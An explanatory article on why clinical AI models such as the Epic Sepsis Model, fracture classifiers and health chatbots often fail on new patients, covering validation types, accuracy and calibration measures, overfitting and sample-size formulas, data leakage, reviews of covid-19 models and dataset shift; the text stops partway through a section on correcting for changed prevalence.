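# Why clinical AI models often fail on new patients, and how they should be validated before use

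## How clinical AI models are built and tested

A clinical AI model is software trained on patient data to predict, diagnose or advise. Some models estimate the chance that a hospital patient will deteriorate in the next few hours, some look for fractures or tumours in scans, and some answer medical questions in ordinary language. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, and note that very few models reach routine practice. A common problem is that a model can perform very well on the patients used to build it and much worse on others. A model generalises when it performs about as well on new patients as on the original ones. Whether it generalises depends a good deal on how it was built, and poor testing can hide a failure to do so.

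### Three kinds of model

A risk score is a number calculated from entries in a patient's health record. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used example, scores patients' risk of sepsis, which is organ failure brought on by an infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. The model's maker, Epic Systems, also sells the record software that many of those hospitals use. Version 2 of the model computes a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes for each emergency or admitted patient. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the model as of August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

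An image classifier takes an image and returns the probability that it shows a particular finding. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier for hip fractures trained on 17,587 X-rays from 6,768 patients. Such a model is given labelled images, and the training procedure adjusts it until its outputs match the labels, without anyone specifying what a fracture looks like.

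The third kind is the general-purpose language model, which learned to produce text from a huge body of writing on many subjects, including medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a health section of ChatGPT where users can connect their health data, and the company began opening it to American adults in July 2026. People were using chatbots for health anyway. Yam's (2026) Pew Research Center survey report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that Americans were using them to try to diagnose themselves and understand lab results. Nearly all of these users called the information helpful, though this doesn't show that it was accurate.

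Language models are harder to test than the other two. A sepsis score gives a numerical answer to one fixed question, and researchers can check that answer against what happened to the patient. A chatbot accepts any question, and Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that its answers may vary with the wording of the prompt and may contain fluently written errors. Testers must first choose the cases and decide what counts as a correct answer. Most validation terms were developed for risk scores, so they are easiest to learn using a risk score as the example.

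### From patient records to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants a score that warns of sepsis a few hours before staff would otherwise notice it. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) advises a team to decide, before working with any data, which patients the model is for, what outcome it predicts, who will use it and where, and which decision it will inform. Here the patients are adults on the wards, the outcome is sepsis, the user is a nurse, and the decision is whether to call a doctor.

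**Data collection.** The team extracts three years of records. Staff wrote them to care for patients and bill for that care, not to train a model, so the records reflect the hospital's mix of patients and its routines. A university hospital that takes difficult cases from the whole region will have sicker patients than a small general hospital. Nurses on one ward may take temperatures every four hours, while nurses on another take them only twice a day.

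The team must label each past patient as having sepsis or not, and because no laboratory test supplies that label, it has to use a rule. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong and colleagues applied them, a patient counts as septic if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics starting at around that time, and if the patient's organ function worsened by two points or more on a standard scale. The first two conditions depend on what staff did, so more patients qualify where doctors order cultures freely, and a patient whose infection nobody suspected is labeled as not having sepsis. The share of patients labeled septic also depends on which rule the team chooses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the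 same 198,494 hospital visits and got sepsis rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

**Predictors.** Next the team chooses the inputs, such as age, heart rate, white cell count and current drugs. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, distinguish measurements of the patient's body from what they call clinician-initiated data, such as a prescription or a non-routine test order. An order for a blood test at three in the morning suggests that a doctor is worried, and is often more informative than the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare the two, the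 timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did. A sepsis score built on such inputs will partly model how this hospital's doctors behave when they are concerned, and doctors elsewhere may behave differently.

During training, an algorithm searches for the combination of predictors that best reproduces the labels. In logistic regression, the traditional method, each predictor gets a weight, and the algorithm chooses the weights that bring the predicted risks closest to the actual outcomes. Version 2 of the Epic model uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Both methods can pick up any pattern that improves the fit, whether it reflects biology, local practice, or chance. Learning patterns that are due to chance is called overfitting.

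The finished model estimates a patient's risk, and the hospital must choose the threshold at which that risk triggers an alert. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a medical choice, not a statistical one. Alerting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine false alarms for every true case, which makes sense only if missing a case is about nine times as bad as a needless check. A short-staffed ward might reasonably choose a higher threshold. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. At the four American health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the Epic score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another.

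When the model triggers an alert, the nurse sees a message on screen and examines the patient, and the doctor may order cultures and antibiotics. All of this goes into the record. If the team retrains the model two years later, the new training data will partly reflect the effects of the model's earlier alerts.

### Measuring accuracy

In this example, the hospital runs its score on 1,000 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis. The counts below are invented but fall within the range that Wong and colleagues found for the Epic model.

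| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Both are calculated from patients grouped by outcome, which the nurse does not yet know when an alert appears. At that moment, the nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is 24 of 120, or 20%, so four in five alerts are false.

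Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same score, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to 11%.

Accuracy, the percentage of patients classified correctly, is close to useless for a rare condition. The score above classifies 88.8% of patients correctly, while a model that never gave an alert would classify 96% correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. It is 75% for the score and 50% for the model that never alerts. However, it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which is almost never appropriate in medicine.

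Unlike all of these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not change when the threshold moves, because it is calculated from the scores themselves. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 40 × 960 = 38,400 possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the patient with sepsis had the higher score in 32,640 of them.

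Because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, a model can have a high AUROC even when its predicted risks are far too high or too low. In their 2024 guide, Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by 100. The AUROC would not change, but no patient would reach a 10% threshold. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who have the outcome, would reveal the error. Among patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. If the sepsis score gave the 1,000 patients an average risk of 8%, it would predict 80 cases where 40 occurred.

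Predictions can also be right on average but wrong for the patients with the highest and lowest predicted risks. Statisticians check for this with the calibration slope. They convert each predicted risk *p* to its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on those values, and take the coefficient. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is zero, 75% of patients given a 90% risk have the outcome, as do 25% of those given a 10% risk.

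Poor calibration has practical consequences even when the AUROC looks fine. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two British scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease in 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional 20% threshold, however, the well-calibrated score picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other, which overestimated risk, picked out 206. (Some commercial scores are not meant as probabilities at all. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, an Epic score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.)

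### Which patients to test on

Each of these measures can vary widely depending on which patients' records are used to calculate it. Using the training patients makes the model look best, because it has already fitted their peculiarities.

Internal validation tests the model on patients from the same source as the training data. In a train-test split, the team sets aside a random portion of patients, often 30%, for testing and trains the model on the rest. In cross-validation, it divides the patients into equal groups, usually five or ten, trains on all but one group, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every group has been the test group. The average result is the estimate of the model's performance. With either method, the team should divide the data by patient, not by record. The hip-fracture developers had more than two images per person, and using images of the same hip for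 both training and testing would cause data leakage, meaning that information from the test patients, or from the outcome itself, reaches the model during training.

Many papers present a random split as an independent test. Collins and colleagues call that label a misnomer because both portions come from the same dataset, with the same doctors, machines and coding habits. They also note that researchers may be tempted to repeat the split until they get a good result. They prefer cross-validation or bootstrapping, which are resampling methods that let the team use every patient to build the model. But no form of internal validation can show how a model will perform at another hospital.

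Temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the same place. Efthimiou and colleagues class it as internal, while the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues counts it as external, so it is safer to call it just "temporal validation". External validation tests an unchanged model on patients from another place, trial or population. Local validation tests it on patients at the site where it will be used, so a good result from an external validation in Leiden can't serve as local validation for a hospital in Ohio. A hospital can also run a silent evaluation, in which the model scores live patients but clinicians don't see the scores. These types can overlap. Dutta and colleagues trained the Epic model on their hospitals' patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024 with the scores hidden, which made the test local, temporal and silent.

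### Three separate questions

Much confusion about clinical AI comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. Internal validation measures a model's accuracy on patients like those in its training data, and exams and simulated cases do something comparable for language models.

A model's accuracy at a new hospital depends on dataset shift, the difference between the data the model was built on and the data it is used on. Theory and controlled experiments can explain why accuracy falls when a model moves. Tests on records from other hospitals measure the fall at those hospitals, but only a local test measures it at the hospital considering the model.

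*Do patients do better when it is used?* A model can be accurate at the hospital that uses it without improving patients' outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a model on little more than patients' background details and the first day's hospital charges, without any test results. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. Much of what such models pick up may be the clinicians' own suspicions, and an accurate alert changes nothing if the doctor already suspected the problem. Researchers can use records to estimate whether acting on a model's output could be worthwhile by calculating its net benefit, which weighs true alerts against the harm of false ones. Observing the model in live use shows how staff respond to its alerts. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need to compare care with and without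 the model, most reliably in a randomised trial. Regulators' files record which of the three questions a manufacturer answered before its product went on sale.

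## Why small patient samples give unreliable models

A hospital team building a sepsis score may have tens of thousands of patient records, but most of what a model can learn about sepsis from them comes from the patients who developed it. For a rarer outcome, such as cardiac arrest on a ward, the same records might contain only a few dozen cases. Software can fit a model to so few cases just as easily, and the model will usually appear to perform very well on the patients used to fit it.

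### How overfitting happens

Suppose a team wants to predict which children in hospital with an infection will become severely ill. It has records of 105 children, 8 of whom became severely ill, with 100 yes-or-no facts about each child. Suppose also that each fact is true of about half the children and is unrelated to how ill they become.

Any one fact has a 3.5% chance (9 in 256) of being true of at least 7 of the 8 severely ill children. With 100 facts, three or four will look like strong predictors. The training algorithm will select them because they improve the fit to these 105 children, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from real predictors. Among the next 105 children, each of these facts will be true of about half the severe cases, so predictions based on them will be no better than guesses. If the team had 80 severely ill children instead of 8, an irrelevant fact would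 have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being true of at least 70 of them.

The numbers of children in this example come from a real model. It is one of dozens in Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review that its authors kept updating during the pandemic. Four of the early models looked like this:

| What the model predicted | Patients used to build it (with the outcome) | Patients used to test it | Reported result |
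|---|---|---|---|
| Severe covid-19 in children | 105 (8) | The same 105 | F1 score 1.00 |
| Covid-19, from blood tests | 108 (12) | 107 from the same source | AUROC 0.99 |
| Covid-19 pneumonia, at a fever clinic | 132 (26) | 32 later patients | AUROC 0.94 |
| Covid-19 pneumonia, from scans, blood count and history | 178 (69) | 116 from another source | AUROC 0.85, calibration slope 0.56 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. The downward trend in the last column is what overfitting would produce, but it doesn't prove overfitting by itself, because the four models were hand-picked and have different tasks.

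Chance also distorts the weights of predictors that do matter. If age raises the risk of severe illness, its effect will look too large in some samples and too small in others. An algorithm that selects predictors is more likely to keep age when its effect looks large. These distortions make predictions too extreme, which may be why the last model in the table had such a low calibration slope, although differences between the two groups of patients could also have contributed.

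As Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, overfitting depends on how many predictors the team considered, including the ones it dropped, so the number in the finished model is a poor guide to the risk. The model for children used only two blood tests, but if its developers had picked those two from fifty, the risk would be that of a fifty-predictor model. Some predictors also need more than one weight in the equation. Tumour grade with three levels needs two, and a curved relationship between age and risk needs at least two. Statisticians therefore count the weights the algorithm has to estimate, called parameters, rather than the predictors.

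### Why events matter more than records

For a yes-or-no outcome, the effective sample size is roughly the size of the smaller group, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), a reporting guideline. A database of 100,000 admissions with 60 cardiac arrests therefore has an effective sample size of about 60. Data from another 100,000 patients without an arrest would give a more precise description of ordinary patients, but no information about what precedes an arrest.

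Medical images can inflate the apparent sample even more. A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, so 50 patients with 200 cross-sections each provide 10,000 images of only 50 pairs of lungs. According to a formula from survey statistics, *N* images, with *m* from each patient and a correlation of ρ between images of the same patient, carry about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 images carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The formula is for estimating an average, but the same reasoning applies to training a classifier. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 18 papers that applied neural networks to CT scans to diagnose covid-19, of which only seven used whole scans and the rest used separate cross-sections or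 pieces of them.

A good result from a small sample also doesn't show that the sample was large enough. In *Impact of Dataset Size on 3D CNN Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Classification* (2025), researchers trained classifiers for bleeding in the brain on 20 to 50 patients with a bleed and 20 to 150 without. For one type of bleed, the AUROC was relatively high with the fewest patients without a bleed, fell as the researchers added more, and then rose again. A team that stopped at the smallest sample would have seen the good result but not the later drop.

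### How many patients are enough

The traditional rule is ten events per parameter. It comes from simulations in the 1990s that mostly examined whether the weights were right, not whether the predicted risks were. Riley and colleagues propose calculating the number for each project instead. For a logistic regression with a yes-or-no outcome, their main criterion for limiting overfitting is

*n* = *p* / ((*S* − 1) × ln(1 − *R*²/*S*))

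where

- *n* is the number of patients needed to build the model;
- *p* is the number of candidate parameters, not counting the intercept;
- *S* is the shrinkage factor, the number by which the team would have to multiply all the weights to make the predictions correctly spread out in new patients, usually set at 0.9;
- *R*² is the Cox-Snell *R*², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the team expects the model to explain in new patients.

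The formula follows from an older estimate of overfitting, which Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) set out in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*. The likelihood ratio statistic, *LR*, measures how much better a fitted model matches its training data than a model without predictors does. Each useless parameter adds about 1 to *LR* on average, by chance. So *p*/*LR* is roughly the share of the improvement that chance would produce, and *S* = 1 − *p*/*LR* is the share that should remain in new patients. The *R*² in the training data equals 1 − exp(−*LR*/*n*) and is too high by a factor of about 1/*S*. Substituting *R*²/*S* for it and solving for *n* gives the criterion.

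A model with 20 candidate parameters, a shrinkage factor (*S*) of 0.9 and an expected *R*² of 0.1 needs about 1,700 patients (1,698 in the published example). This is 20 divided by 0.01178, where 0.01178 = (*S* − 1) × ln(1 − *R*²/*S*) = −0.1 × ln(1 − 0.111) = −0.1 × −0.1178. If 30% of the patients have the outcome, there will be about 509 events, or 25.5 per parameter, whereas the rule of ten events per parameter would require only 200 events.

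For yes-or-no outcomes, an *R*² of 0.1 is better than it looks, because the maximum is well below 1. It is 0.71 when 30% of patients have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do. Guessing an expected *R*² of 0.05 instead of 0.1 would raise the required sample to about 3,500. Riley and colleagues recommend guessing low. They calculate that a model with 30 parameters for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy, needs 5,249 women if 5% have the condition. That sample would include 263 women with pre-eclampsia, or 8.75 per parameter, so the ten-event rule would have been slightly too strict here.

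The team must also check other criteria, such as whether the sample is large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, and use the largest sample size that any of them requires. A worked example in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) has 19 parameters and an unusually high expected *R*² of 0.356. The overfitting criterion requires 378 patients, but a separate criterion, which limits how much better the model's fit may look than it is, requires 488.

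The sample size formula assumes an ordinary logistic regression, a reasonable guess at *R*², and new patients from the same population as the old ones. Even under these conditions, it can give too small a number. Pate and colleagues tested it on thousands of simulated populations, drawing 250 training samples of the recommended size from each. When the AUROC achievable with unlimited data was between 0.80 and 0.85, the calibration slope typically averaged 0.84, not the intended 0.9. When that AUROC was below 0.7, the formula gave more patients than necessary. A method that finds the sample size by simulation came much closer to the target slope on average. The slope still varied a lot from sample to sample, so a hospital, which builds its model on one sample, may get a slope far from the target. The researchers call the sample size criteria the absolute minimum.

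### Why flexible models usually need more

A logistic regression with 20 predictors might have 25 parameters. A boosted-tree model with the same 20 predictors can split each at any value and combine them in any order, so it can fit far more patterns, and more of them will match the sample by chance. Riley and colleagues cite simulations in which machine-learning methods needed more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and some still overfitted with more than 200 events per predictor.

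Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, found more varied results. They simulated outcomes using the records of 217,216 British patients with acute coronary syndrome and 54,081 with heart failure, and measured the average error in predicted risk. To meet the target for this error, boosted trees needed two to three times the sample recommended for regression, even when the researchers had generated the outcomes with boosted trees. Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, missed the target even with 12 times the recommended sample. When the simulated outcomes followed a pattern that suited none of the methods, simple regression needed 12 times the recommended sample.

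Neural networks for images often generalise well despite having millions of parameters, so it is less clear how the reasoning above applies to them. In their review, Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that events per parameter may not be a useful guide for these networks, and that it is difficult to tell in advance whether a given number of images will be enough. Many developers start with a network already trained on everyday photographs, which might reduce the number of medical images needed, but Roberts and colleagues found it unclear whether this helped much.

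A similar approach now exists for patient records, using networks pretrained on many artificial tables. In *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, Brima and Atemkeng (2025) found that these networks ranked first on records from a Boston emergency department, while boosted trees ranked first on intensive care records from many American hospitals. The two databases cover about 425,000 and 200,000 stays respectively, so the comparison is more informative about rare outcomes than about small samples.

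Sample-size calculators for flexible models have started to appear. *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one based on repeated sampling from 13 large health datasets. The calculator estimates how many patients a tree-based model needs to reach a chosen fraction of the AUROC it would have with unlimited data. This standard can be lenient. In the paper's example, 85% of an AUROC of 0.80 is 0.68, which few doctors would find useful. The calculator also does not account for calibration.

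### What penalties, simpler models and cross-validation can repair

Developers who cannot get more patients can penalise large weights during training, which pulls extreme predictions back towards the average. One popular penalty, the lasso, also drops some predictors by setting their weights to zero. Penalties improve calibration on average, but developers have to estimate the right strength from the same small sample. Riley and colleagues note that if a model looks excellent by luck, the estimated penalty will usually be too weak, so the correction is least reliable when it is most needed. The lasso's choice of predictors can also change completely from one small sample to another.

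Pate and colleagues found the same problem with bootstrapping. In this method, the team draws new samples from its own patients with replacement, refits the model on each, and averages the refitted models' calibration slopes on the original patients. In the study's simulations, the resulting correction was nearly right on average, with a median error of 0.007 compared with 0.032 for the older formula, but it could be far off in any one small sample.

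Simplifying the model is a more dependable remedy, provided the team does it before looking at the outcomes. Cutting the pre-eclampsia model from 30 candidate parameters to 20 reduces the required sample from 5,249 women to 3,500. The team can use earlier research to decide which parameters to cut. If it instead drops the predictors that look unpromising in its own data, it still needs the larger sample, because it has considered all 30 parameters.

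Cross-validation mainly serves to reveal overfitting. It does not repair a model, although developers often use it to set the strength of a penalty. In small samples, it measures overfitting imprecisely. Dividing the 105 children into five groups would leave one or two severely ill children in each, and the result would depend heavily on which severely ill children were in each group.

### Errors that make internal results look too good

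An internal test is informative only if the test patients had no influence on the model. Data leakage violates this condition, often without the developers noticing.

If a team randomly splits a pool of CT cross-sections, 200 from each patient, almost every patient will have images in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can do well by matching a test image to a nearly identical training image. Splitting by patient prevents this, but only if the team knows which patient each image came from. Roberts and colleagues found public collections of covid-19 images that had been assembled from other collections and released under a new name, which they call Frankenstein datasets. One of these combined several collections, one of which already contained another. Developers who trained on one collection and tested on another could be testing on images they had trained on. One paper reported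 an external validation on a dataset that included both datasets used to train the model.

Leakage can also happen before the split. Suppose the team with 105 children uses data from all of them to pick the three or four most promising facts, and then runs cross-validation. Those facts will appear to predict severity in every held-out group, because that group's data was used to select them. To avoid this, the team must repeat the selection in each round, using only that round's training patients. Finally, the outcome can leak into the predictors. In four of the papers that Roberts and colleagues examined, whoever assessed the predictors already knew the patients' outcomes.

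Choosing among models on the test set has a similar effect. If 20 models guess at random on a test set of 100 patients, 10 of whom have the outcome, each model's true AUROC is 0.5, but the best of the 20 will score about 0.68 on average. With 1,000 patients and 100 outcomes, the best would score about 0.56. When a team tries 20 models and reports the best score on those same patients, part of that score is luck. The remedy is to choose the model on one set of patients, test it on another, and report doing so. Of the 215 neural-network papers that Roberts and colleagues excluded for poor documentation, 132 did not adequately explain how the developers selected the final model.

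The same thing can happen across a whole field. When many groups compete on one public dataset, the leading model's advantage will come partly from the peculiarities of that dataset, even if every group handled its own split properly. Publication adds another round of selection. If 20 teams each test one worthless model on 100 patients and only the best result is published, readers will see an AUROC of about 0.68 but not the other 19 results.

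### What reviewers found in the covid-19 models

Researchers built hundreds of covid-19 models within months, and most of these errors appeared in them. By April 2020, Wynants and colleagues had found 66 models in 51 studies, with AUROCs reaching more than 0.99. They judged every model at high or unclear risk of bias and advised against using any of them. The final version of their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which the BMJ accepted in July 2022, covers 731 models and validations. Of the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare, 545 were at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 408.

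Roberts and colleagues concentrated on chest X-rays and CT scans. Their review, published in revised form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, found 2,212 papers in a search to October 2020. After screening for relevance and adequate documentation, the team examined 61 closely and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Forty-seven of the 61 had only internal validation. Sixteen used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group, often without saying so. A model trained on those images and on adults with covid-19 may learn to tell children from adults. Wynants and colleagues list a scan classifier with a related problem. Its AUROC of 0.996 came from a test in which the covid-19 patients were Chinese and the others American.

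"High risk of bias" is a judgement about methods. It means the reported accuracy is probably too high, not that anyone has shown the model to fail. Some of the cut-offs are arbitrary. For example, Roberts and colleagues counted fewer than 500 covid-19 images as too few, but acknowledged that no firm number exists for neural networks. Still, the two reviews used different samples of papers and reached much the same conclusion.

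### Whether practice has improved

Researchers now have formulas and free software for calculating sample size, and the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline requires them to justify the size they used, but most still don't seem to do so. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which 27 of 152 machine-learning studies, and 5 of 62 in another set, gave any justification, most commonly that these were the data available. Mitsakakis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the vast majority of such studies still report no calculation. Reviews of particular fields found similar problems. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) describes datasets as often too small and rarely justified, and *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models* (2025), on predicting the height or weight of fetuses and children, found that developers rarely considered sample size.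 *Learning from drops* (2026), on cancer tests that use blood and other fluids, found only two papers with a sample-size estimate. Those two aimed for AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.98, which are optimistic assumptions that make a small sample look sufficient.

Some fields have more data. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies of intensive care patients, with training sets of 394 to more than 403,000 people. Sample size was no longer the obvious weakness, but the reviewers rated 44 of the studies at high risk of bias, and only 14 included external validation. Many studies also relied on the same patients. Of the 47, 23 used one public database from a single Boston hospital and 15 used its successor, so the field as a whole may have overfitted to those patients. In 37 studies the developers compared several models,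 so how they chose the final one matters a good deal.

It is harder to tell whether leakage has become rarer, because outsiders usually need the code and data to detect it, and only 13 of the 61 covid-19 imaging papers came with published code. Sometimes the printed results are enough to reveal a problem. One kidney-injury study in the review by Shi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.94 in internal validation, but also a sensitivity and specificity of 1.000. A model that separates patients perfectly at any threshold has an AUROC of 1, so these figures can't all describe the same predictions on the same patients. The perfect figures may well come from the training data.

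## How data change between hospitals, patients and years

A model with none of the faults described in the previous section can still perform badly at another hospital because of dataset shift. In that case, the model has learned patterns that are real at the hospital where it was trained but different or absent elsewhere, whereas an overfitted model has learned patterns that arose by chance.

### Four kinds of change

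Let *X* be everything the model receives about a patient and *Y* the outcome. Each hospital has its own joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*), which describes how often each combination of patient details and outcome occurs there. It can be split in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y*|*X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X*|*Y*)

where

- P(*X*) is the mix of patients;
- P(*Y*|*X*) is the risk of the outcome for patients with particular details, which is what the model tries to estimate;
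- P(*Y*) is the prevalence of the outcome;
- P(*X*|*Y*) is what patients with the outcome, and patients without it, look like in the data.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) describes three basic types of dataset shift. Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*), the distribution of the predictors. Prior probability shift is a change in P(*Y*), the distribution of the outcome, and concept shift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), the probability of the outcome given the predictors. Under the paper's definition, a model fails to generalise when its predicted risks differ from the true P(*Y*|*X*) at the new site. Differences in how staff measure *X* or *Y* can alter any of these distributions, so these differences need a separate category.

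The mix of patients can differ even between neighbouring hospitals. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared four Boston hospitals in one health system and found that the average age was 35 at one and 46 at another. A model that estimates risk correctly at every age will also be correct in an older population, but a model that fits 35-year-olds well may predict poorly for 60-year-olds if its training data included few of them.

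AUROC can fall even when every predicted risk is correct, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, which often enrol similar patients. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trials, and about a third of the drop occurred because the trial patients were more alike.

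The prevalence of a disease can differ between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

Ren and colleagues found a change in P(*Y*|*X*) between two hospitals when they modelled the odds of readmission within 30 days of discharge. A stay ten days longer was associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital but 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's Hospital. A model trained at either hospital would therefore adjust for length of stay in the wrong direction at the other. Differences in discharge practice, or in which patients have long stays, could produce such a reversal.

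Measurement can vary between clinicians. In another ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients, and the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Some asked about it more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted. Computer codes can also vary between hospitals. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, a study of kidney injury prediction, found that all six of its sites coded injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic, differently. Only the training site's codes gave a signal strong enough for the model to pick up.

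The meaning of an outcome can also change. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Better measurements can also make a model perform worse, because its weights were fitted to cruder ones.

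Several of these changes often happen together. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Predicted risk rose at least partly because P(*X*) changed, as patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Mortality fell anyway, so P(*Y*|*X*) changed too, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so it did not reveal that the model increasingly overestimated risk.

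### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Prevalence is the easiest change to correct, because the calculation needs only one new number. Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
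| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |

The predicted risks will be too high at the second hospital, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. It is simplest with odds, which for a risk *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

odds of the condition given *X* = [P(*X*|*Y* = 1) / P(*X*|*Y* = 0)] × [P(*Y* = 1) / P(*Y* = 0)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical these details are of patients with the condition than of patients without it. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone has looked at the patient. If P(*X*|*Y*) is the same at both hospitals, so is the likelihood ratio, and only the prior odds need replacing:

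new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the prior odds drop from 0.25 (20/80) to 0.0204 (2/98), a ratio of 0.0816. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.0816 after correction, or a risk of about 7.5%. A predicted risk of 90% becomes 42%. In a logistic regression, the correction subtracts 2.5 from the intercept and does not change the AUROC.

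The correction is valid only if P(*X*|*Y*) is unchanged, which can be partly checked by comparing a model's AUROC, and its sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, between two hospitals. These measures depend on P(*X*|*Y*) but not on prevalence, so if any of them differs by more than chance, P(*X*|*Y*) has changed. In the study of 17 centres, every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93), so prevalence was probably not the only difference between the two groups.

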